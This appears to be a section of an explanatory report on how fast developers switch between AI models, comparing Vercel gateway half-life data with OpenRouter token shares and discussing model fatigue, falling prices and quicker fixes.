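### How quickly customers switch

Vercel, which hosts web applications, runs a gateway that gives developers access to many labs' models. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reported that Vercel put the half-life of a model on this gateway at six weeks in November 2026, and that most of the traffic went to models less than two months old. If use halves every six weeks, a model keeps a quarter of its traffic after 12 weeks and about 5 per cent after six months. Most customers would then have left long before OpenAI or Anthropic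 retired the model.

In earlier data from Vercel (2026), Claude Fable 5 reached 22 per cent of Opus 4.8's request volume within four days of its release in June, just as the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw it. GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, was among the most used models on Vercel's gateway after two weeks.

Figures from OpenRouter, a similar service, seem to show the opposite. Tunguz (2026) found in *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* that about 84 per cent of tokens went to models that scored more than 10 per cent below the state of the art (SOTA) on the Artificial Analysis index. The share going to models near the top fell from 17.5 to 14.6 per cent between November 2025 and May 2026. In one week of August, six models handled 80 per cent of the volume at an average of $0.50 per million tokens, compared with $20 for Fable 5.

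The two findings are compatible because Vercel measured a model's age and Tunguz measured its rank. A company might use 80 per cent of its tokens to sort customer emails with a cheap model released last month, and 20 per cent to write software with the best model, also released last month. All its tokens would go to new models, but 80 per cent would go to a model below the top. When a better cheap model appeared, the company would switch its email sorting to that one and still not use the best model for it.

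Large customers do mix models like this. An earlier Vercel report covering more than 200,000 teams found that those working at scale used 35 or more, according to Endigest's *AI Gateway production index*. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reported that in August 2026 open-weight models handled 56 per cent of the gateway's tokens but took only 14 per cent of estimated spending. The average open-weight token therefore cost about an eighth as much as a proprietary one. Measuring use by tokens rather than spending gives more weight to cheap bulk work and less to difficult work on expensive models.

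OpenRouter and Vercel do not represent the whole market, because services that make switching easy attract customers who want to switch. Tunguz acknowledges that OpenRouter's figures exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. He expects big companies to settle on one or two suppliers and keep using a model once it does a job well, which would produce a much longer half-life than the one in Vercel's data. In spending data he cites from the payments company Ramp, Fable 5 accounted for 6 per cent of Anthropic tokens a month after launch. Customers couldn't use the model for 19 days of that month, so the figure is weak evidence of slow adoption.

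### Model fatigue, lower prices and quicker fixes

Tunguz counted about 20 model releases a month from the major labs from November 2025 onwards. After the crowded first week of September 2026, Zhen Lu, who runs the AI cloud company Runpod, told CNBC that "model fatigue" had become a real problem. He was excited by the new models but thought companies were under pressure to keep attracting attention. IT之家's account of the CNBC story said executives and IT managers were spending a lot of time comparing prices and abilities.

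Suresh Vasudevan, chief executive of the start-up Clockwork Systems, said that if his company wanted to compare ten models for a task, it might test only five, because testing uses valuable computing power. This halves the cost of testing, but the company may miss the best model for the job. Vasudevan still thought that incremental updates mattered, and that people living through rapid growth find it hard to see how far they have come.

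Fast replacement also benefits customers. Developers had complained that Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote too much, and Google addressed this 63 days later in Gemini 3.6 Flash, which also cost less. With yearly releases, developers might have waited until the following spring. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the average price per token on Vercel's gateway fell by 23.2 per cent in August 2026. Some of that fall came from customers switching to cheaper models rather than from price cuts, but they could switch only because good cheap models had appeared.

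In *AI Releases Are Accelerating...Even More?*, a newsletter writer called Ilia reports that faster releases both helped and hindered his work. He had put off a software upgrade for a client because earlier models got stuck halfway, but Claude Sonnet 5 completed it without help. He also found that faster releases broke his routines more often and that outdated prompts wasted his time. One person's experience is weak evidence about the average customer.

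Buyers can reduce the fatigue by ignoring most launches. Noah Faro of Farsight thought only two recent models, Claude Fable 5 and the Chinese Kimi K3, had really changed the industry. But a company that paid attention only to such breakthroughs would have missed the price cut that came with Claude Opus 5.5 later that month.
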